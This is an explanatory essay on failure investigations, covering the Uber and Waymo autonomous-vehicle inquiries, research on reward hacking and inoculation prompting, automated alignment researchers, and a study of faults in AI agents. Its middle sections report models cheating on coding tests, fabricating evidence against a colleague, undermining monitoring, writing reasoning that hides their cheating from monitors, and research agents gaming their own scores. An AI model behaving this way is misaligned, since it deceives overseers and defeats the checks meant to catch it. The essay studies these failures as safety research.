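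Naming the operator first arguably hides a design failure. NTSB investigators themselves called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the loss of attention that sets in when a machine rarely fails. If the lapse was typical, Uber's system depended on attention that people do not reliably sustain.

The operator's inattention still contributed to the crash. She broke a rule she knew, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But the crash might also have been avoided if Uber had left the Volvo's braking on, kept the object's history or put a second person in the car. The evidence does not show that her inattention was a more fundamental cause than Uber's choices.

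The objection fits the statement of probable cause better than the NTSB's work as a whole, because all six of the agency's recommendations went to organisations. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also accused Uber's managers of complacency because they had removed the second person when the tests were going well. But none of the recommendations covers the software, so a developer who read only those would not learn to keep an object's past positions when its label changes.

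### A person as the only backup

The NTSB cites research that found people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when the machine rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

A hypothetical example shows how this reduces the benefit of better software. Suppose the software fails once every 10 hours and the operator misses 5% of those failures, so one failure gets past both every 200 hours. Engineers then make the software a hundred times more reliable, but the operator, who now sees a failure only once every 1,000 hours, misses half of them. One failure now gets past both every 2,000 hours. The car is ten times safer, but it would be a hundred times safer if the operator still missed only 5% of failures.

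An attentive backup driver also needs enough time to act. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. A design rule for human backups could require the company to measure how long people need to take over and to give them at least that much warning.

After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends the supervisor a report when the driver looks away for several seconds, and it worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking on. The braking adds more protection than a third person would, because it does not depend on anyone's attention.

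### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, although 62 held testing permits in California. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it. It asked an association of state vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber's unit to finish setting up a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks.

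In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March. But the NTSB cannot make an agency carry out a recommendation. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements when the crash report appeared, 20 months after the crash. Pennsylvania, which received no recommendation of its own, had published new guidance in July 2018, and its officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance.

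Uber had made most of its technical changes by December 2018, eleven months before the NTSB's final report. Investigators had told the company about safety problems as they found them, which partly makes up for the slow final report. Uber expected to complete its safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its driverless-car unit to Aurora, another developer.

The tests of Uber's corrections were limited. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Engineers had changed the software with that crash in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other crossings. On the road, Uber tested the changes on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph and reported no increase in false alarms. That supports the changes only under those conditions, and the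 crash happened at a much higher speed.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis. In 2025 some of them began driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal when a bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known failure caused by the new software |
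| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a correction in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more school buses in Austin, Texas |
| 3 March | NTSB publishes preliminary findings |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the recall worked |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. The car first stopped for the bus, then drove around its front, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of it from a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had very likely been other such incidents.

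Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it wrote and NHTSA published. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off. The feature had not caused this before the release. Waymo's correction made waiting for the bus more important than getting out of its way. The company said no collisions had occurred.

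Violations continued after the correction. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, Austin's school district counted five in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November cases may have involved cars without the new software, but Waymo had updated every car by December. The updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to a letter quoted by Government Technology.

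The January incident had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The human backup in Tempe had failed to act, but this assistant gave a wrong answer after the car had already stopped. A safer rule would let a remote answer release the car only when its own sensors no longer detect the signals. Cars might then wait too long behind a bus with a stuck signal, but that is a much smaller risk.

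Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Waymo considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on a recall. That comparison is relevant to whether Waymo's cars are safer than ordinary ones, but it can't show whether the correction worked.

NHTSA's new review, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency opened it because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March 2026. The review does not establish that the correction failed, and the NTSB's March findings do not name a probable cause.

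The correction could have lowered the incident rate even though "a majority" of incidents came after it. Suppose 40 incidents occurred in the two months before the correction and 60 in the nine school months after it. The monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds, from 20 to fewer than seven. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, says the total count is hidden, so outsiders cannot calculate the real change.

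### Testing a correction on the road

Waymo validated its correction before releasing it, as engineers should. But such a test usually recreates the conditions engineers know about, which did not include a remote assistant making a mistake. In a field test, engineers count how often the failure happens, whatever the cause.

Such a test takes longer than Waymo's rollout did. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.65 a week. If the correction had done nothing and citations kept arriving independently at that rate, the chance of two weeks without one would be e⁻³·³, or about 4%. Two weeks without a citation would therefore have been fairly good evidence of some improvement. The next violation in Austin's count came on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the rollout.

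It takes much longer to show a large improvement. For 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its old value, Waymo would need about 18 weeks without a citation. Weeks in the summer holidays hardly count, because the cars rarely encounter stopped school buses then. This makes Waymo's claim of no citations since March weaker evidence of improvement, though the period still includes several months of school.

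Citations are also a poor measure, because someone has to record the violation and issue the citation. Waymo found the first known failure through its own monitoring, and that failure led to no citation. The company could instead log every encounter with a stopped school bus and check automatically whether the car remained stopped. Before releasing a correction, it could also decide how many encounters it needs and what result would lead it to restrict the cars near schools. Anthropic's engineers faced a similar problem in 2025, when they fixed one cause of a compiler fault and exposed another.

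### Powers that AI laboratories' reviewers lack

The car inquiries relied on legal powers that outside reviewers of AI laboratories mostly lack.

| | Car investigators | Outside reviewers of AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an inquiry | The agencies decide | The company usually has to agree |
| Records | The agencies can demand them | Access depends on an agreement, but can be extensive |
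| Independence | The company cannot withhold the next investigation | Reviewers may depend on future invitations |
| Publication | Detailed findings, though NHTSA withheld a key figure | Some public reports, with redactions |
| Corrections | NHTSA can pursue a defect; NTSB can only recommend | Reviewers can only recommend |

The gap between outside AI evaluators and the NTSB is smallest in technical access. For the Tempe crash, Uber gave NTSB investigators the sensor data and video and replayed the data for them. The evaluators that signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2026 may see more than that, including source code and training data. But METR and Redwood Research could study only one week of the Hugging Face incident, on terms OpenAI had agreed to. The NTSB could follow the Tempe crash from the braking software to the company's management and the state's rules, and could even criticise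 NHTSA, another federal agency.

Companies also risk less when they speak openly to the NTSB, because the law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Reports by AI laboratories' outside reviewers do not have that protection. Companies can also take part in an NTSB investigation as formal parties, as Uber and Waymo did. This gives them some influence over the facts that investigators receive, but the NTSB writes the conclusions.

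The NTSB can also publish preliminary findings before it determines the cause. It did so 50 days after the January incident in Austin. AI reviewers could also publish preliminary findings while the model involved is still in use.

The Austin investigators also had footage from the school buses' own cameras, which Waymo did not control. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's laboratory, the company often holds the only records. A legal right to see those records would help only if the company were also required to keep them.

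## Producing a failure on purpose: experiments on reward hacking

After the Tempe crash, investigators had simulations but could not repeat the actual events with one part of the software changed. AI researchers can often come close to this by training several copies of the same model, changing one condition between them, and seeing which copies fail.

OpenAI suspected its training rewards after the flattering update of April 2025 and again after the break-in of July 2026, but it published no such experiment in either case. Anthropic published one in November 2025 on the related question of whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also becomes worse in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported the results in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

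"Emergent misalignment" is bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which a model trained only to write insecure code went on to lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

### How Anthropic induced the cheating

A model can learn to exploit a loophole only if it tries the loophole at least once, so Anthropic first gave its model the necessary knowledge. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes the two methods, which Golechha, Black and Bloom copied at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic either described the loopholes in the instructions for each task or trained the model on synthetic documents that mentioned them, such as invented news articles and research papers. In the second method,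 it then briefly trained the model on coding transcripts before using reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

An automatic check scored each program by running tests on it. The model could cheat by ending the program with a signal of success before any test ran, redefining equality so that every comparison came out true, or altering the test report so that failures appeared as passes.

Anthropic then ran six evaluations unrelated to these tasks. In some, the model answered questions about its goals and opinions. Others placed it in a story in which it could gain something by doing harm. In one of these, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by inventing a violation by a human colleague. Another tested whether the model interfered with plans to monitor it. The overall misalignment score is the average rate of bad answers.

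*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that had learned to cheat reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and worked against human oversight. The documents alone did not raise Anthropic's overall score, which suggests that the harm came from practising the tricks rather than from reading about them. However, Jose and Stastny note that Anthropic avoided an initial effect only with a particular set of documents, diluted to 1% of the training text.

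### Changing one condition at a time

Jose and Stastny's own experiment shows the logic most clearly. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The problems were much like the impossible tasks that OpenAI's agents faced in 2026. Jose and Stastny then varied the training.

| Training | Cheating by the end | Misbehaviour elsewhere |
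|---|---|---|
| Loopholes open | Nearly always | Clear rise |
| Loopholes closed | None | No comparable rise |
| Loopholes open, instructions say cheating is acceptable | Nearly always | About as low as in models that never cheated |
| Loopholes open, after documents that approve of cheating | Nearly always, and learned sooner | Higher than without the documents |

Models trained with the loopholes closed did not show the same damage, so reinforcement learning on code does not cause it by itself. The models in the third row, which had permission to cheat, cheated as much as the others and collected the same kind of reward, yet they behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. So the damage depends on how the model interprets the cheating, as well as on the cheating itself.

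The documents were meant to give the model the same permission in advance. About 56,000 of them presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Every direct test indicated that the model had learned this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended that position in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than a model trained without the documents. Jose and Stastny think such documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, in this case between cheating and being bad. Their result suggests that checking whether a model now says the right things is not enough to test a correction.

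The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The four models trained on the documents had overall scores from 0.37 to 0.55, while the five trained without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. Nine models can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents made no difference, the chance that the four highest scores would all fall in the documents group is 1/126, or 0.8%. That is the lowest probability this test can give with nine models, however large the gap.

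### Why permission might help

The third row of the table shows *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and removes the instruction afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) described the method in the same month, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Jose and Stastny report that of the remedies Anthropic compared, this most reliably stopped cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour. Ordinary safety training after the event worked less well, and Dubiński and colleagues note that it left Anthropic's model misbehaving in some contexts but not others.

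A pupil who fools a marking machine because the teacher asked the class to find its flaws learns something different from one who does it in secret. Golechha and colleagues suggest, as a rough account, that a model moves from doing bad things to being a bad model. Permission to cheat blocks that step because the cheating is no longer bad.

Tan and colleagues explain this more mechanically. Training changes a model most when the model gives the examples a low probability, and the instruction raises the probability of the behaviour. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, and training raises both figures to 99%. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is a natural scale for these changes because it tracks the internal scores from which a model computes its probabilities. On this scale, the model moves 7.5 without the instruction, from −2.9 to 4.6,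 but only 2.4 with it, from 2.2 to 4.6. The smaller change leaves less to affect other behaviour, and the model can tie part of it to the instruction, which is absent when the model is in use.

Small experiments support this account. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training examples carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, they taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on this invented fact worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the fact.

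Researchers also checked whether any extra instruction would work. For a model trained to write insecure code, an instruction that mentioned hidden errors prevented the wider misbehaviour, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors failed to. The second instruction served as a control, and its failure rules out the possibility that the method works only because the instructions differ between training and use.

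To study reward hacking, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of their four inoculating instructions, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, presumably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two other small models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time during training with such an instruction, and almost never after researchers removed it.

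Success means different things in these studies. Wichers and colleagues reduced the cheating itself, whereas the models in Tan and colleagues' experiment kept writing insecure code but stopped misbehaving elsewhere. That result might satisfy a developer who only wants to prevent the wider misbehaviour, but it would not satisfy a customer who receives the insecure code.

### Limits of the instruction

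Inoculation can only be used against failures somebody has already seen, because the developer has to know about a behaviour to write an instruction for it. The wording of the instruction also matters. When Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Instructions that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training tended to protect best against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, no instruction produced any cheating before training, so this measure could not predict which would protect best. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reported the same difficulty. Its instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted trait, perhaps because the untrained model refused harmful requests.

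As a side effect, inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined more willing to misbehave when asked, and one of the two also complied more often with other harmful requests. Preliminary tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, which is a concern for commercial models because their training is very long. Permission to cheat can also speed up cheating in reinforcement learning, where Golechha and colleagues' models learned to cheat soonest when the instructions asked for it.

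Closing the loophole is therefore the better correction when a developer can find it. Inoculation is useful for loopholes nobody has found yet, if the instruction describes them well enough.

### A remedy that hides the symptom

*Countdown-Code* concludes that the cheating was tied to the instruction rather than deeply learned. That is reassuring as long as nothing like the instruction appears when the model is in use. To test what happens when something does, Dubiński and colleagues applied three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment, confirmed that the models looked well behaved on the usual questions, and then asked the questions again with a cue from the training data.

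| Remedy | Bad behaviour in the usual test | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| Mix insecure code with ordinary chat (GPT-4o, 90% insecure code) | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Train on 10,000 good conversations afterwards (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Inoculate against a Hitler persona (GPT-4.1) | Rare in most runs | Near 100% |

In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as code. In the third row, it was the inoculating instruction itself, and the measure was how often the model said its name was Hitler. Without inoculation, the model did so 31% of the time, so inoculation made the behaviour rarer in ordinary use but far more common when the cue was present. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates in some runs.

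This matters for reward hacking because ordinary requests can resemble the inoculating instruction. Jose and Stastny began theirs by telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, and a programmer might easily type something similar. It is an open question whether that would revive the wider misbehaviour in a commercial model, but it would be easy to check.

Dubiński and colleagues addressed the objection that their experiments differed from Anthropic's. They had mostly trained models to imitate another model's answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, the exact instruction produced bad behaviour 11.6% of the time instead of 21.6%, and similar or opposite instructions produced none. The change also helped one of two other models. Including the model's written reasoning in the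 training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. So the risk is probably smaller in Anthropic's setting than in the table, though not zero. Dubiński and colleagues also say the remedies can still be worth using, because they often lower the rate of bad behaviour even when a cue is present.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) later found the same weakness when it tied the unwanted behaviour to an invented word. Every instruction containing the word raised misbehaviour, and negating the instruction often did not help. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that instructions that bring the behaviour back more strongly put the model in an internal state closer to the one the original instruction produced. This similarity predicted the strength of a cue better than a comparison of the wording did. A developer could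 use it to choose suspicious instructions for testing.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair that restores the inoculating instruction after training and teaches the model to respond as it does without the instruction. This repair covers only the cues that somebody thought to include, so engineers still need to search for others.

These experiments support a design rule that developers can check. After changing a model's training to fix a failure, they should repeat the safety evaluations with instructions and formats from that training, including the reverse of each instruction. A clean result on the standard questions is little evidence of how the model will behave in the cases where the failure is most likely to return.

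### Does it happen in other models?

Anthropic ran its experiment on its own model and training tasks, which outsiders cannot use. Golechha and colleagues therefore rebuilt the experiment with two families of open models, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, in four sizes. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent.

One of the worst cases was a small Olmo model that had read the synthetic documents. It invented evidence against the human colleague in 65% of trials, but gave bad answers at most 5.5% of the time in three other tests. Repeating the training from a different random start gave 39% on the colleague test. The comparison model, which had no loopholes to exploit, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so cheating doesn't account for all of the 65%. Both GPT-OSS models failed to learn cheating from the documents alone. When they learned it from descriptions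 in the instructions, the larger one misbehaved hardly more than its comparison model.

The researchers found that Anthropic's automatic graders often marked open models as misaligned when the models were only confused, evasive or incoherent. They replaced the graders with a stricter one and dropped two of the six tests. These changes make their rates hard to compare with Anthropic's, but probably more accurate for small models.

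Inoculation gave no clear benefit in Golechha and colleagues' experiment. On two tests, the models with the highest rates of bad answers had received inoculating instructions. In reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made this part hard to interpret. If only a few percent of answers are bad without a remedy, the remedy can't lower the rate by much. Jose and Stastny, who borrowed two of the tests, found a larger effect from the cheating and a clear benefit from inoculation. This is better evidence for the remedy, but it comes from one model.

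An earlier OpenAI study points to the same variation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, and the model scored 0% on the study's main misalignment test. The researchers then looked for subtler deception. They also found that an internal feature linked to toxic characters had become more active, despite the 0% score. That model learned from examples instead of rewards, so it differs from Anthropic's in training method as well as developer.

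Golechha and colleagues suggest several explanations for the weaker results in open models. A model trained on three tricks may memorise them, while one trained on hundreds might develop a general habit of looking for loopholes. Smaller models may also associate cheating with bad character less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense that they are the ones cheating. Researchers can test each explanation by changing one condition, for example by adding more tricks or training on documents that condemn cheating. The wider misbehaviour is a real risk that depends on the model and the training, and nobody can yet predict how large it will be for a new model.

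### How natural was the failure?

Anthropic called the misalignment "natural" because nobody trained the model to misbehave outside its coding tasks. The cheating was less natural, because the researchers had told the model about the tricks and the tasks allowed a small, known set of them. In OpenAI's July incident, by contrast, agents had developed their own ways around broken tasks over months of training.

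Golechha and colleagues defend the set-up by arguing that documents about reward hacking could easily enter a model's training data, and may have done so already. This is fair, since people discuss these tricks openly online. The team also admits that its own version was less realistic than commercial training, because it skipped several stages and didn't dilute the documents with ordinary text.

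Golechha and colleagues also found an unintended effect. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. With a higher penalty, some models cheated about as often but wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. A monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the cheating. The evidence comes from a few runs, and the researchers do not claim to have established the cause. But this would be a serious side effect for a company that relies on such monitors, as OpenAI does.

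An induced failure is most useful for showing that a cause *can* produce an effect and for comparing remedies under equal conditions. It does not show that the same cause contributed to a particular real incident.

### Automating the search for remedies

Anthropic has also tried to correct known failures faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models. The version on Anthropic's research blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

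| Failure | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source does not support |
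| Social bias | Content that depends on a person's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Serving a proxy instead of the user's real goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers where the model does not know |

Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote a short paper before seeing any score. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes. It could not copy answers from a stronger model. The search lasted up to 48 hours.

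A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%, which gives a score of 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of zero, so a method could not succeed by doing well on two tests and failing to improve the third. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

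For each failure, the agents mostly settled on a single approach from the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers, selected because they didn't give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. For jailbreaks, they combined training on safe answers with changes to the part of the model's internal state that governs refusal.

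Chen and colleagues tested the results on cases the agents had not optimised for. On a hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced bad behaviour in almost every setting of Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke such behaviour in another through long conversations. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that passing a single regression test is not enough to show that a failure is fixed.

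### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. The researchers had 2.5 years of experience on average, and all had published on at least one of the ten. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, which Chen's team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

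The study does not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans never saw how their ideas performed. An agent could try again after damaging the model's abilities, but a researcher whose idea did the same got a zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the ability check with a score above zero, though some of those ideas might have needed only a small adjustment.

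The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high, because the highest of 150 random errors is typically about 2.6 times their usual size. That cannot explain a 65-point difference on deception, but it could decide a close contest. A fairer test would give people as many hours to revise their ideas as the agents had, then score the winning methods again. The authors add that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better.

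The agents are cheaper in any case. Each cost about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding training compute. A researcher at $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for one idea. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine those methods. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

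### Scores as targets

Chen and colleagues found that the agents themselves engaged in reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the automatic reviewer. The study excluded all 39 attempts, only one of which had ranked among the top three attempts for its failure.

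The true rate may be higher, because the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems built from the same weights and data tend to make the same mistakes, and that the mistakes left after optimisation are the ones people are least likely to notice. Chen and colleagues reply that fixed tests, rather than anyone's opinion, decided whether a method worked in their study. This reply holds to the extent that the tests measure the failure itself, and the hidden benchmark strengthens it, but it does not cover failures that no test measures.

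In the most ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The agent used about 2,400 training examples to bring the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score in this trial, so the score was no longer an independent check. Anthropic's full training also has to prevent more than these ten failures.

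The study also does not establish why the models failed. A method that lowers a deception score may remove the cause, or it may only teach the model to be honest in conversations that look like the tests. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Dubiński and colleagues' method suggests also adding cues from the new training data to the tests to see whether the old behaviour returns.

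The agents also need a failure that somebody has already described and measured. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as the first danger of relying on the agents, since an agent without a benchmark has nothing to improve. They propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Somebody would still have to notice the failure in use and keep the transcripts.

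## Sorting thousands of faults in AI agents into types

Developers of open-source agents handle complaints and repairs on GitHub, a website for sharing code, which leaves a public record of what went wrong. A user describes a problem in an "issue", and a developer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request". Developers of other projects can rarely learn much from a single issue. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sorted several hundred of these records to find out which kinds of fault recur, what symptoms they produce and what causes them.

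### From 24,193 records to 34 types

The researchers searched GitHub for projects associated with the term "AI agents". They kept those written in Python with more than 1,000 stars (user approvals) and at least 30 issues. A manual check left 40 projects. A keyword search of their closed issues and accepted pull requests gave 24,193 records, and filtering by language and file type reduced these to 19,947. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then removed the records it classified as unrelated to a fault, which left 13,602.

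The study's count of 13,602 documented faults is approximate. On 68 hand-labelled records, GPT-4.1 was right 83% of the time and caught 97% of the real faults. About two-thirds of such records were real faults, so these figures imply that nearly one in five of the records it kept was not a real fault. A complaint and its repair can also appear as two separate records.

The researchers could not read all 13,602 closely, so they drew a random sample of 385. That size comes from a standard formula, 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2, which gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points for a share near one half. The margin is much less useful for rare faults. For example, errors from actions running at the same time appear three times among the labelled symptoms, which is compatible with a true share from about 0.2% to 2.5%.

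The sample kept the proportions of the full collection. It has 234 records from frameworks (general code for building agents), 75 from libraries, 39 from tools and 37 from finished applications. The results therefore describe the problems of people who build agents better than the problems of people who use them.

Two authors read the records in batches of 25 without a fixed list of categories. They gave each record a short label, such as a mismatch in request parameters, and met after every batch to settle doubtful cases. Then they grouped the labels into 34 fault types, the types into 14 categories, and the categories into four areas that match the parts of an agent.

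| Area | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | An agent did not stop because its rule for ending was faulty |
| Context and memory | 67 | A program crashed when one part returned nothing and another expected a set of values |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | A program sent a search service options that the service did not support |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | An installation failed because a package did not work with the user's version of Python |

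These counts add up to 370, so 15 of the sampled records are missing from the totals. Nearly half the faults in the largest area (72) concern software packages and the environment they run in. This area accounts for 42% of the faults and has little to do with a model's reasoning.

Shah and colleagues conclude that faults in agents differ fundamentally from those in traditional software. Their counts only weakly support this, because they did not sort the faults of ordinary Python projects in the same way, and package conflicts are common in those projects too. The counts do support the more practical conclusion that a team prepared only for bad reasoning will be unprepared for many of the faults it meets.

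### Symptoms and root causes

The researchers also labelled each record with one of 12 symptoms and one of 12 root causes. The most common symptom was an error in reading or validating data (80 cases). Only 24 cases involved strange behaviour by the agent itself, such as repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role. These cases are harder to diagnose because the program often keeps running.

The most common root cause was mismatched data formats (101 cases, 28%), where one component, often the model, produces loosely structured output and the next requires an exact format. The second was "dependency drift" (79 cases, 22%), where an outside package has changed and no longer works with the code that relies on it.

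A label like this can hide the cause an engineer needs to know. In the study's example of dependency drift, the crewAI framework would not install on Windows because it required a package that does not support Windows. The researchers recommend specifying the exact version of each package, which helps when a newer version breaks something. It would have helped here only if an earlier version had run on Windows.

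"State management complexity", the third most common root cause, is even vaguer, and engineers can't fix it directly. They can reproduce and fix specific faults in this category. In one project, for example, different steps built the record of the agent's state with different fields, and later steps crashed when they looked for missing ones.

The root causes have some support because the study used closed issues and accepted repairs, which often show which change made a failure go away. That is better evidence than a complaint alone, but the researchers acknowledge that developers' explanations on GitHub can be incomplete or speculative.

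### Reading an association rule

An association rule is a finding that records with one label tend to have another. The study's strongest rule links a symptom, failed package installations, to a cause, dependency drift. Of the 385 records, 28 had the symptom, and 26 of those also had the cause.

- *Support* is the share of all records that have both labels: 26/385, or 6.8%.
- *Confidence* is the share of records with the first label that also have the second: 26/28, or 93%.

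A rule's confidence means little unless we know how common its second label is overall. Dependency drift explains about 22% of all faults, so it is roughly four times as likely as usual when an installation fails. Data format mismatches explain 28% of all faults, so a rule predicting them could pass the study's 30% confidence threshold even if the two labels were almost unrelated.

The strongest rule is one of the least useful, since a developer who cannot install a package will suspect the packages first. A more helpful rule links strange behaviour by the agent to how it handles its state, where a developer whose agent keeps repeating itself might not think to look. State handling was involved in 12 of the 24 cases of strange behaviour, or 50%, compared with 14% of all faults. With only 24 cases, though, the true figure could be from about 29% to 71%.

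A rule that links a type of fault to a symptom can also be weaker in the other direction. Two-thirds of the faults in exception handling (the code that deals with errors) led to an unhandled exception, an error that nothing catches, but only 18 of the 45 unhandled exceptions (40%) came from this type of fault. The 40% is the relevant figure for a developer, who normally starts from the symptom and looks for the fault.

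Shah and colleagues say that the rules show which labels occur together and do not establish causes. Elsewhere they make a stronger claim, describing the same rules as paths by which failures propagate through an agent, but the rules don't include the order of events. The same people also assigned both the symptom and the cause from the same record, so their expectations may have created part of the link.

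### What developers thought of the types

The researchers then asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each of the 34 types was to their work, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.97, and 122 said the classification broadly matched their experience. This is good evidence that the types are recognisable, but it doesn't show that two developers would give the same fault the same label. The researchers also recruited some of the developers from contributors to the 40 projects, who would be likely to recognise faults from their own work.

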